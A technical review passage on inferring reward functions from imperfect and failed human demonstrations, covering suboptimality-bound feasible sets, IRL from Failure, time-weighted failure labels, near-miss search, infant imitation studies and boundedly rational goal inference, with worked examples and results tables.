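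Schwarzer and colleagues report near-perfect scores on the benchmark that Shah and colleagues introduced. They also prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method makes the best possible predictions on average. But it can still get individual people's rewards wrong. Suppose that in the training data, half the people who walk past the noodle shop value noodles at 3 and the other half at −1. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict 1 for all of them, which is wrong for everybody.

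The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. If experienced operators provide the training data and beginners use the robot, the network may misinterpret the beginners' failures. Someone must also supply the true rewards, which is feasible when researchers assign people a goal but much harder when they are trying to find out what people want in their own homes.

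### Asking about the unclear parts

When the person is still available, the learner can ask, "If both were open, would you rather have noodles or go to the café?" The answer distinguishes between the two explanations of the lunchtime walk because it doesn't depend on a false belief about which place is open.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) automates this for robot arms. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close the cup gets to another person. The demonstrations would look much the same if the teacher didn't mind the cup being close. The robot uses a method from the researchers' earlier work to sort the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left unclear and those that don't matter. A language model helps identify the last group. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards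 its conclusions about the second and assumes that the weights of the third are near zero.

The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, so it ends up asking about the unclear features. It also tells the person what to look at, such as the distance between the cup and the other person.

In simulation, starting from ten demonstrations, this method beat standard ways of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the number of questions was small. In a study with real users, the better starting point and the explanations each improved the inferred reward, and they worked best together. The simulation suits the method because the simulated teacher ignored some features. Someone who consistently misjudged the distance to the cup would be attending to that feature with a bias, and the robot might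 conclude that the feature had been taught well.

The extra data are a list of possible features and a few answers from the person, much less than a dataset of known rewards. The robot still needs a model of the person to interpret the answers. Merker and colleagues assume that people choose the better trajectory with Boltzmann-like noise, and that after an explanation they consider only the features the robot mentioned. If the robot mentioned distance but the person rejects a trajectory because the cup tilts, the robot will wrongly attribute the choice to distance.

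### Does filtering avoid the problem?

Filtering out failed attempts can help a learner whose model of the person is wrong. In the kitchen example, removing the detours makes the best route also the most common one, which is the condition Skalse and Abate require for recovering the optimal policies. Filtering also removes the gross errors that would most mislead an overconfident learner.

The wrong filter can violate the same condition. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the person usually chose the safe action, but a threshold of 5 left only winning gambles. A filter can also assume the answer to the question the learner is trying to settle. If someone grades lunches by whether the person ate noodles, every walk past the shop counts as a failure, and the remaining trips show a person who always chooses noodles. Grading by whether the person had lunch on time keeps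 the walks to the café, so the data still includes choices based on the false belief.

The learner also needs a model of the person to interpret the runs it keeps, and assuming optimality leaves the least room for errors. The kitchen filter keeps both eight-step and ten-step runs. If both are optimal, they must have the same return, so the learner has to conclude either that the two extra steps carry no penalty or that something on the longer route gives a reward of 2. Allowing for noise avoids that conclusion, but the problems with γ and with beliefs about where actions lead affect the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models alike, even if every demonstration succeeds. In principle, the anti-planner problem also arises with successful runs, because someone who wanted to break the mug but was very bad at it would produce the same run.

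Filtering is therefore most useful when nobody can find out why the attempts failed but somebody can grade them reliably. However, reliable grades also give partial information about the reward. A team that has them for many tasks has some of what it needs to learn what people's failures mean, but it loses that opportunity if it deletes the failures. If the cause remains unknown, the learner may still be able to use a failed attempt, for example by using a specified limit on how far the person falls short of the best behaviour.

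## Can the reward be recovered with no good demonstrator at all?

A learner can narrow down the reward function without knowing why people fail if someone can give it a limit on how far they fall short. Suppose a supervisor is confident that an operator's average return is at most ε below the best possible. The learner can then rule out any reward function under which the operator falls short by more than ε, whether the operator is biased, tired or still learning.

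Kim and colleagues apply this idea to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be good. They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy, d, which gives the share of time the person spends taking each action in each state (with the usual discount on later steps). The person's average reward, r·d, is the sum of each reward multiplied by its share of time. The suboptimality gap compares this with the best that anyone could do:

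gap(r, d) = highest average reward of any policy under r − r·d

For a demonstrator with a bound of ε, the learner rules out every reward function that gives them a gap above ε. The reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound form the feasible reward set. Doubling every reward would double the gaps, so Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

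### Three actions, two demonstrators

Suppose a decision has three actions, A, B and C. Demonstrator 1 splits their choices evenly between A and B, and demonstrator 2 splits theirs evenly between B and C. Each has a bound of 0.1.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Gap of demonstrator 1 | Gap of demonstrator 2 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
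| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Under the rewards in the top row, the best action is worth 0.5. Demonstrator 1 averages 0.425, which is within the bound, but demonstrator 2 averages only 0.25.

Although B is the only action that both people use, it is the best action in only half of the surviving set (measured by area), and it is the worst in the third row. An upper bound limits how bad a person's mixture of actions can be, but it doesn't identify which actions in the mixture are good.

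In longer tasks, finding the highest average reward normally means solving the whole task again for every candidate reward. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding an unknown number v for each state, which must satisfy

v(state) ≥ reward + γ × expected v(next state)

for every action. Any such v is at least as high as the best achievable value. If (1 − γ) times its average over starting states is within ε of a demonstrator's average reward, the true gap is within ε too. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear programming solver can search over v and the rewards together.

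### What weak demonstrators add to an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an easier case, in which one demonstrator is optimal and there is a known bound on how much worse each of the others performs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each bound must hold from every starting state.

In their simplest example, the optimal person takes action 1, a weaker person takes action 2, and the two behave identically afterwards. The optimal person's choice shows only that action 1 is worth at least as much as action 2. If we also know that the weaker person does at most 0.5 worse than the optimal person, then action 1 is worth at most 0.5 more than action 2. This rules out a quarter of the remaining reward functions, while a bound of 1 rules out none.

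More generally, a weaker demonstrator limits how bad an action can be if they take it and the optimal person never does:

shortfall of the action ≤ ε ÷ (discounted visits to the state × probability of the action there)

Suppose a state is visited once and a demonstrator has a suboptimality bound of 0.5. If they always take a given action there, its shortfall is at most 0.5, but if they take it only one time in ten, the limit rises to 5. A weaker demonstrator adds nothing where they act just like the optimal one, so the most useful demonstrators here are nearly optimal but act differently.

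Poiani and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated forest-management task with ten states. The weaker demonstrators were policies that a planning algorithm produced before reaching the optimal one. For many actions, these demonstrators reduced the upper limit on the action's shortfall from 10 to a much lower value. But the researchers calculated these limits from the true reward, which a real learner wouldn't have.

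The smaller set also takes more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the problem is at least as hard as learning from the optimal demonstrator alone. When the bounds are tight, the required number of samples also has a minimum that grows in proportion to

ε² × number of states ÷ (allowed error² × p³)

where p is the lowest probability with which any weaker demonstrator takes an action they ever take. If the rarest slip becomes ten times rarer, this minimum rises a thousandfold. These results also let the learner ask what each demonstrator would do in any state, which is more than a fixed set of recordings allows.

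### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator and keep only people with bounds. A new person can never enlarge the feasible set. The set shrinks exactly when some surviving reward gives the newcomer a gap larger than their bound. An easier condition to check, which guarantees that the set shrinks, is

ε < α ÷ n

where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used and α is the share of time the newcomer spends on other pairs. Demonstrator 2 spends half their time on C, and demonstrator 1 had used two actions, so any bound below 0.25 is tight enough. In large tasks this condition is severe. If earlier demonstrators used 1,000 pairs, even someone who does only new things needs a bound below 0.001. A newcomer who misses this threshold may still shrink the set.

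Shrinking the set of surviving rewards is only useful if those that remain are close to the truth. Let d\* be the occupancy of the truly optimal policy. Kim and colleagues measure error by the largest gap that d\* has under any surviving reward. If this worst-case gap is 0, d\* is optimal under every surviving reward. Kim and colleagues give two guarantees, both of which assume that the declared bounds don't exclude the truth.

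One guarantee depends on how close the demonstrators are to optimal:

worst-case gap ≤ smallest value of (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε)

Here d and ε can come from one demonstrator or from a weighted average of several, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in time shares. But averaging can't cancel out mistakes. If every demonstrator spends at least 20% of their time on actions the optimal policy never takes, those actions also make up at least 20% of any average, so the distance is at least 0.4. In the three-action example, if B is the right action, the theorem gives a limit of 1.1, although no gap can exceed 1 and the true worst-case gap is 0.2.

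The other guarantee doesn't ask for anyone close to optimal. Take a wrong reward r, meaning one under which d\* has a gap larger than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d\* optimal, such that

(r − r′)·(d\* − dₖ) > 0 and εₖ − δ ≤ gap(r′, dₖ) ≤ εₖ

So under r′, demonstrator k is close to their limit, and switching to r increases d\*'s lead over them. Under r, demonstrator k therefore trails d\* by more than εₖ − δ, and d\* trails the best policy by more than δ. Demonstrator k is then more than εₖ behind the best policy, which violates k's bound and rules out r. If every wrong reward has such a demonstrator, the worst-case gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators is enough under a slightly stronger version of this condition.

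The requirement is stricter than sufficient coverage, which is how they describe it, because it implies that d\* does better than demonstrator k under the wrong reward. If the only rewarded action is one that d\* never takes, d\* gets no reward and can't do better than any demonstrator. The theorem therefore can't give a δ smaller than the gap of d\* under such rewards. In the three-action example, with B as the right action, the reward (1, 0, 0) gives d\* a gap of 1, so this theorem gives no useful guarantee either. The feasible set can be much more accurate than either theorem guarantees.

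### When fitting behaviour goes wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that the error of two common alternatives can stay large on data where the error limit for their own method is arbitrarily small. Their counterexample for maximum entropy IRL has two actions. Suppose one person takes the right action 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, while three others always take the wrong action and have a bound of 1. With β = 1 for everyone, the maximum entropy learner gives the wrong action a reward of 1 and the right one 0. The three people don't affect the feasible set, because a bound of 1 excludes nothing, and the good demonstrator's bound allows the wrong action's reward to exceed the right one's by at most about 0.01.

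A maximum entropy learner could also ignore the three by giving them a β of 0. The proof covers learners that set every β to a positive value before fitting the reward. For any such values, enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one.

The other counterexample concerns methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. It has one optimal person, two mediocre people who nearly always take the same inferior action, and one person who always takes a worthless action. The learner receives only the comparisons in which each of the others beats the worst person. It gives all the reward to the mediocre pair's action, because that action accounts for two of the three wins. Adding the missing comparisons, in which the optimal person beats the mediocre pair, would fix this. The feasible-set learner avoids the problem because it receives a bound for every person.

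### A grid with hidden portals

Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated 20-by-20 grids with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that lead to other squares. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks past it. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal, so none is close to optimal.

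The learner received 100 journeys from each person and used a bound of 0.1 for everyone. The table shows the gap of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | One person | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
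| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the best evidence that a learner can recover a useful reward without a good demonstrator. Each person contributes one piece of knowledge, and the learner uses the bounds to combine them.

The coverage theorem can't explain this result, although Kim and colleagues attribute it to the theorem. A traveller can walk to a square near the middle of the grid and stay there by repeatedly trying to use a portal that doesn't exist. If that is the only rewarded action, the optimal policy has a gap of about 0.6, so the theorem can't guarantee a smaller gap.

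The comparison may also understate how well maximum entropy IRL can perform. The rewards must sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, so under most reward functions β = 1 describes a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. A higher β might have improved the method's results.

They then tried the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A correct solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could name only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name.

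The model preferred the correct solution 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing, because most of the tool names in its training data were "unknown".

In this experiment, the feasible-set method also received a deliberately bad solution to each problem, with every tool name replaced by "unknown", and was trained to favour the demonstrators over that solution. The gains therefore come from the bounds and the bad examples together.

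### Who supplies the bound?

With this method, the difficulty is in measuring how far demonstrators fall short of optimal, rather than in explaining why they do. If the true rewards in the three-action example are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), each demonstrator has a gap of 0.2, so a bound of 0.1 on the gap excludes the true rewards, while a bound of 1 is too loose to exclude any rewards.

The learner gets no warning when the bounds are too tight, because a constant reward satisfies any upper bound and so the set of feasible rewards is never empty. In the three-action example, setting both bounds to 0 leaves only the constant reward.

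Poiani and colleagues give formulas for finding a bound without knowing the reward. If the weaker person differs from the optimal one only in using a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, a valid bound is

2 × |γ − γ′| ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the bound is about 1.8, compared with a largest possible gap of 10. With γ′ = 0.8, the bound is 10, so it excludes nothing. A similar formula covers someone who has false beliefs about where actions lead. Both formulas require knowing what kind of mistake the person makes, which a bound was supposed to make unnecessary. Another formula needs only a limit on how often the weaker person's choices differ from the optimal person's, but then someone has to know what the optimal person would do.

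Kim and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown bound by starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking how well the system performs on separate data. That check needs a measure of performance that doesn't come from the inferred reward, so it raises the same problem as choosing the threshold for a return filter. The bound's units also make it hard to judge. In the portal grid, the average reward is 0.0005, so a bound of 0.1 is 200 times the average, and few supervisors could say whether an operator meets it.

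A graded score makes a slightly wrong bound less damaging. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) scores each reward by how far the demonstrator's gap from optimal lies outside a declared range. Suppose the learner assumes a person is optimal, and that person eats a muffin when cake is available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 1. A strict rule would reject both. If the gap under the true reward falls just outside the range, that reward still scores close to 0, which marks it as nearly compatible.

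Scores can also take less data to learn than the complete feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that estimating that set can require at least as many observations of the demonstrator as there are states, even in tasks with a simple linear structure. In the same tasks, the data needed to estimate scores doesn't grow with the number of states.

### Choosing among the survivors

Even with correct bounds, the feasible set contains the constant reward and others that are nearly as uninformative. Kim and colleagues propose two kinds of extra constraint. Under one, any action that no demonstrator tried must be suboptimal by some margin. This keeps a robot away from untested behaviour, but it excludes the true reward if no demonstrator tried the best action.

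The other approach uses known differences between people's average rewards. If Ana's average is at least 0.05 higher than Ben's, a constant reward fails because it would make their averages equal. These differences add up, so if Ben's average is also 0.1 higher than Carla's, every remaining reward must separate the best and worst behaviour by at least 0.15.

The learner still has to pick one reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximizes the average demonstrator's advantage over a clearly worse baseline policy, such as choosing at random. In the three-action example, this selects a reward of about (0.27, 0.47, 0.27), so the robot would choose B.

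This rule favours whatever people do more often than the baseline, so it can repeat a common mistake. For example, we can reduce the kitchen to a choice between two routes and treat the 100 people as one demonstrator who takes the detour 70% of the time. With a bound of 0.1 and a baseline that picks each route half the time, the rule selects a reward that puts the detour ahead by a third, even if the direct route is better.

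Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the feasible rewards instead. When a robot has to act in a new environment, picking any feasible reward works well only by luck, and preparing for the least favourable one can make the robot too cautious. Planning with the average gives the policy with the smallest average shortfall across the feasible rewards. For the three actions, the average is about (0.32, 0.36, 0.32), which still slightly favours B. The average depends on how the rewards are weighted, and Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstration.

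### Adding someone who is known to be bad

All the bounds so far limit how much worse a person can be than the optimal person. Poiani and colleagues also consider people who are worse by at least a certain amount. This reverses which demonstrators are useful, because the set of possible rewards now shrinks most when someone is very bad and behaves differently from the optimal person.

Suppose the three-action example has a third demonstrator, who chooses A half the time and C half the time and is known to be at least 0.1 below the best. This rules out the constant reward, which gives them a gap of 0. It also rules out (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), under which they would be optimal.

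B must now be a best action under every surviving reward. If A were best, demonstrator 2's bound would limit A's reward to 0.4, and the third person's gap would require C's reward to be at least 0.2 lower than A's. That leaves at least 0.4 for B, so B ties with A. The same argument applies if C is best. The worst-case gap therefore falls from 0.2 to 0, even though nobody chose B more than half the time and the person who settled the question never chose it.

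## Does a failure show what to avoid, or what the person was aiming at?

When someone carries a mug across the kitchen and drops it at the dishwasher door, a robot should avoid the breakage, but the walk shows where the person wanted the mug to go. A learner given only the recording and the label "failed" could use either fact. It may learn to keep away from the dishwasher if it avoids everything in the recording, or to break mugs if it treats the outcome as what the person wanted.

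### Pushing the reward away from failures

Shiarlis and colleagues treat failures mainly as examples of what to avoid. Their algorithm, IRL from Failure, extends maximum causal entropy IRL, which finds the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations. The extended version must still match the successful runs, but it also gains by differing from the failed ones. It maximises

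causal entropy + Σ θₖ × zₖ − (λ ÷ 2) × Σ θₖ²

where zₖ is the policy's average for feature k minus the average in the failed runs, and θₖ sets how much that difference counts. The last term keeps θ from growing too large, and a larger λ makes the failures count for less.

Each feature has two weights, one from the successes and one from the failures, and its reward is their sum. The algorithm repeats three steps:

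1. Compute the policy for the current reward.
2. Adjust each success weight slightly, lowering it if the policy has more of the feature than the successful runs do and raising it if the policy has less.
3. Set each failure weight to (policy average − failure average) ÷ λ.

Suppose the current policy averages 0.2 collisions per run, the failed runs average 0.8 and λ is 10. The failure weight for collisions becomes (0.2 − 0.8) ÷ 10 = −0.06, so the reward for each collision is 0.06 lower than with the success weight alone. If the next policy averages 0.1 collisions, the failure weight becomes −0.07. With λ = 1, the two weights would be −0.6 and −0.7.

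The success weights change gradually, but the algorithm recalculates the failure weights from scratch at every update, so the policy can swing back and forth. With λ = 0.1, if the policy went from 0.2 to 0.3 collisions, the penalty would drop from 6 to 5 in one update. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, so that the failures have almost no effect, and shrink it by a fixed factor after each update until it reaches a minimum. By the time the failures have much effect, the policy should already resemble the successful runs.

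This arrangement also helps with partial failures. If the failed runs crossed the kitchen just as the successful ones did, both sets have similar averages for the features that describe the crossing. As the policy approaches the successes on those features, it also approaches the failures, so the failure weights on those features shrink towards zero. The failure weight on collisions stays large because the failed and successful runs differ on that feature.

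However, the success weights limit how much the failures can change the robot's behavior. The success weights stop changing only when the policy matches the successful runs, and for a given set of starting positions, maximum causal entropy IRL has only one policy that does. If both sets of weights apply to the same features and the algorithm converges, the success weights will have cancelled whatever the failure weights added, and from those positions the robot will behave as if it had been trained without the failures.

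Failures can still speed up learning, especially when the successful runs contain no collisions. A policy with some randomness reaches zero collisions only if the penalty for them is infinite, so ordinary IRL keeps raising the penalty, but more and more slowly. Failures supply part of that penalty at once. Failures could also have a lasting effect if the designer described them with extra features. The algorithm allows this, but Shiarlis and colleagues left it for future work.

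### Tests with deliberate failures

Shiarlis and colleagues first simulated a robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They generated the successful runs with a policy for one reward function and the failed runs with a policy for another. They ran three tests, each with a different relationship between the two reward functions.

| Test | What the successful runs were rewarded for | What the failed runs were rewarded for |
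|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the target and hitting the obstacle |
| Complementary | Reaching the target | Hitting the obstacle |

In all three tests, IRL from Failure earned more of the successful runs' reward from new starting positions than ordinary IRL did. In the contrasting test, the successful runs already taught the robot to avoid the obstacle, so the failures made little difference to how often it hit it. In the complementary test, the successful runs didn't teach this, and adding the failures made the robot hit the obstacle less often.

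In the contrasting test, Shiarlis and colleagues also checked whether failures still help when successes are plentiful. They raised the number of starting positions for successful runs from 5 to 2,000 while keeping it at 5 for failures, and IRL from Failure still did better than ordinary IRL. But they compared the methods after 60 updates, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary IRL would eventually have caught up.

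The researchers also recorded 47 successful runs in which an expert steered a real telepresence robot towards one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they made 59 failed runs in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. Because nobody knew the expert's true reward function, they ran ordinary IRL on each set of recordings, treated the two results as the true reward functions and generated new demonstrations from them.

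Averaged over six runs, IRL from Failure again did better than ordinary IRL when scored on the expert's supposed reward. The test shows that the algorithm can handle rewards that produce realistic movement, but not that it found what the expert wanted, because the supposed reward came from a first round of IRL and includes any errors made there.

In all of these tests, the failed runs came from someone or something competently pursuing the wrong goal. Training the reward function to score these runs low makes sense because they were never attempts at the task. It is riskier when a person was attempting the task and most of the run was fine.

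### Which part of the run was wrong?

A learner that uses sincere failures has to identify what went wrong in each run, and comparing averages can pick out the wrong feature. Suppose every failed run in the kitchen ends when the mug breaks on the eighth step, while the current policy averages ten steps. With λ = 10, the failure weight for steps is (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = +0.2, which rewards the robot for taking longer, even though the failed runs were short because the mug broke. The success weights should eventually correct this, but only for the situations that the successful runs cover.

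Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied attempts by people using virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot grasp a block or a mug. The failed attempts usually looked like the successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly off a stable position. The recordings included 87 successes and 33 failures for the block, and 76 and 44 for the mug.

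Their method uses the limits that a good action places on the reward. If action a was the best available in state s, the reward weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

for every alternative a′, where μ is the total of each feature that the robot can expect after the action. For each candidate reward, the learner compares the limits implied by the recorded actions with those implied by the candidate's own policy. A candidate becomes more probable if its policy resembles the successes and less probable if it resembles the failures. The early movements should roughly cancel, since both sets share them, which leaves the final approach to make the difference.

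The table shows how much the rewards along the robot's runs differed from those along successful human runs. Methods that used failures received two successful demonstrations for every failed one.

| Method | Uses failures | Block | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' method | Yes | 0.72% | 2.44% |
| Semi-supervised IRL | Yes | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | No | 3.99% | 5.77% |
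| Bayesian IRL | No | 7.15% | 8.42% |

On the block, both methods that used failures did much better than those that didn't. On the mug, the older semi-supervised method gained little from failures, so how a method uses them seems to matter too. But Xie and colleagues built their test reward from the successful recordings. It gave 0.02 for positions in the region where successful grasps ended, 0.01 in the region they passed through earlier and −0.01 everywhere else. The errors therefore measure how well the robot stayed in the regions that successful grasps had covered, which isn't quite the same as learning what makes a grasp stable.

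### Blaming the end

If failed attempts usually go wrong late, a simple rule is to blame the last steps most. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, build their method around trap states, from which the robot can no longer reach the goal, such as after it has pushed its target object off the table. They assume that every failed run ends in a trap state.

The method gives every recorded state a label, which is w(t) in a successful run and −w(t) in a failed one. The weight depends on the step number t:

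w(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1) ÷ (exp(αT) − 1))ᵗ

where T is the last step and α sets how strongly the weight concentrates near the end. In an eight-step run with α = 1, the weights on steps 4, 6 and 8 are about 0.07, 0.58 and 1. A neural network then learns to predict the labels, and its predictions become the reward. If one success and one failure pass through the same state on step 6, their labels of 0.58 and −0.58 average to zero, so the network neither rewards nor penalises that state.

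The person supplies only successful demonstrations. The robot trains on the first version of the reward, practises, adds its own successes and failures to the data and updates the reward. Because the failures are the robot's, they show where it gets stuck, not what the person was trying to do.

In the published version, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight simulated tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, its average return was 201, compared with 114 for the next best method. When a robot arm had to push an object to a target, the averages were −35 and −76. On a simpler reaching task, TW-CRL tied with maximum entropy IRL at about −6, which fits the idea that the method helps most where a mistake can be permanent. In one maze, the learned reward also let the robot find a shortcut that was in none of the demonstrations.

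Further experiments on two mazes tested the parts of the method separately. Training the reward on only successes or only failures made learning slower and the final return slightly lower. Replacing the time weights with a flat +1 for every state in a success and −1 for every state in a failure had the same effect. If someone carries a mug across a kitchen and then drops it, flat labels penalize the walk as much as the drop.

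The assumption about final states fails when a run ends only because time ran out. Suppose the robot is one step from the goal when an eight-step run ends. The method labels that position −1, although one more step would have reached the goal. If a successful run passed through the same position on its seventh step, with a label of 0.96, the two labels nearly cancel and the network assigns almost no reward to being next to the goal. The 2026 version acknowledges that a failed run's final state may not be a true trap, but uses it as a proxy on the grounds that it is more likely to be a trap than a random state from the run.

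Time weights also miss mistakes whose effects appear late. If a robot makes an irreversible error on step 2 but the run continues to step 8, the label on step 2 is only about −0.004. For tasks without a clear success or failure, Li and colleagues sort runs by whether their return reaches a threshold, which again raises the difficulties of choosing a threshold.

Dividing a task into stages makes a mistake easier to locate. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person demonstrates the whole task and marks subgoals, such as the place where a car must turn to enter a parking space. The learner then attempts each stage between subgoals, and the person gives new demonstrations only for the stages where it struggles. The learner also learns from its own failures, using a version of the IRL from Failure update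 that works with neural networks. A failure in one stage doesn't suggest that the others went wrong, but someone has to know where the important stages begin and end.

### Staying close to a near miss

A robot can avoid repeating a failure without moving far from it, if it assumes the person was nearly right. Grollman and Billard proposed this approach in *Donut as I do* (2011) and gave more detail in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012). They argue that a failed attempt shows the robot what not to repeat and roughly what the person thought would work, and that the spread across several attempts suggests how widely to search.

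Their method learns a policy rather than a reward function. It uses bell curves to describe the velocities people chose at each position of the robot's arm, then replaces each curve with the difference between two curves with the same centre. The result has a dip at the velocity that failed and a peak on either side, so the robot tries moving a little faster or slower. The peaks are further apart where people's attempts varied a lot. When the attempts agreed, the dip almost disappears and the robot copies what people did.

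Grollman and Billard tested this on two tasks that required controlling the speed of a single joint. In one, the robot had to flip a foam block onto its end, and in the other, launch a ball into a basket. Starting from two failed human attempts and with no score, the robot took an average of 4.2 trials to flip the block and 6.7 to land the ball. It still needed a way to detect success so that it could stop.

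The approach did much worse when there were more settings to choose. Six people tried to find the right combination of settings, some in a simulated game of mini-golf and some in an abstract version with coloured feedback. Several methods then continued the search from their failures. The method that did best overall ignored most of the failures and searched around the person's last attempt.

In a hard test with a single correct combination, searching near the last of one person's seven failed attempts took 335 trials. A method that searched around all seven while avoiding each of them took 6,547. For another person, searching near the last attempt was slower, taking 64,756 trials compared with 13,000 for a search around all of that person's attempts.

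Knowing what to avoid helps less as the number of possibilities grows. If a task has one setting with ten possible values, a failure rules out a tenth of them. With four such settings there are 10,000 combinations, and a failure rules out only one, plus any similar ones the learner guesses would also fail. The person's last attempt can be more useful because they chose it after seeing how the earlier ones went, so it is evidence of what they thought would work.

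### What eighteen-month-olds infer from a failed attempt

Young children can work out an intended action without seeing it succeed. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed five unfamiliar toys to four groups of ten 18-month-olds. One group watched an adult complete an action with each toy, such as pulling a dumbbell apart. Another watched the adult try and fail three times, for instance because a hand slipped off the end. The adult gave no verbal or facial sign of failure. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

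| What the child saw | Intended action completed |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstration | 38 of 50 trials |
| Failed attempts only | 40 of 50 trials |
| Adult handling the toy without attempting the action | 10 of 50 trials |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 trials |

The two control groups make it unlikely that the toys alone prompted the right action. Children who had seen only failures also didn't seem to find it by trial and error. They took an average of 5.1 seconds to complete the action, compared with 4.0 seconds for those who had seen it succeed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Children could also copy pointless actions, since nine of the ten who watched the adult handle the toys aimlessly reproduced at least one of those movements.

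In a second experiment with 60 children, half watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and half watched mechanical pincers make much the same movements. After seeing the person, 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after seeing the machine. The movement alone was therefore not enough for most children to infer the goal. They seem to have assumed that a person who keeps pulling at an object is trying to do something, and a reward learner needs a similar assumption.

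Meltzoff designed the failures to be easy to interpret. When the adult tried to press a button with a stick, the stick landed to the left of it, then to the right, then too high, so the misses surrounded the target. A beginner who misjudges distance may land short every time, and those misses would suggest a target closer than the real one. The experiment also tested whether children could identify a single outcome, whereas a reward function must specify how much that outcome matters compared with others, such as finishing quickly or not scratching the toy.

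### Inferring a goal from a bad plan

The adult in these experiments had a sensible plan but carried it out badly. People also fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player who wants a blue gem in a maze with locked doors. The player uses a key on the nearest door to get closer to the gem, without first collecting two other keys, and can then never reach the gem.

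A learner that assumes good planning will probably infer the wrong goal when a player who wants the blue gem wastes the key on a door. Suppose a good planner would open that door 0.1% of the time if they wanted the blue gem and 2% of the time if they wanted a red one. If the two goals start out equally likely, opening the door makes the red gem 20 times as likely as the blue one to be the goal. A learner that accounts for players often failing to think ahead might instead assign a 30% chance that someone who wants the blue gem would open the door. If the 2% figure stays the same, the same action then makes the blue gem 15 times as likely as the red one.

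Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the player's planning in three steps:

1. The player draws a search budget, the number of possible situations to consider before acting. Moderate budgets are the most common.
2. The player searches from the current position, usually favouring situations that look close to the goal and cheap to reach, until the budget runs out.
3. The player follows the resulting partial plan, then searches again when it ends or when something unexpected happens.

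In step 2, the probability of exploring a situation is proportional to exp(−f ÷ γ), where f is the path cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ (not the discount factor) sets how random the search is. Unlike the Boltzmann model, which randomizes the choice of action, this model randomizes the search, so a player can carry out a bad plan perfectly.

An algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers the goal by keeping a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the player moves, the algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move, and it replaces those that have become very unlikely. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it or leaves it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal before the player starts.

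Older plan-recognition methods often assume that the player can still reach the goal, so they can't infer a likely goal after an irreversible mistake. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, the blue gem becomes the most likely goal as the player ignores the door to the red gem and uses up the key. Across a range of planning tasks, their method inferred goals more accurately than a form of Bayesian IRL, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

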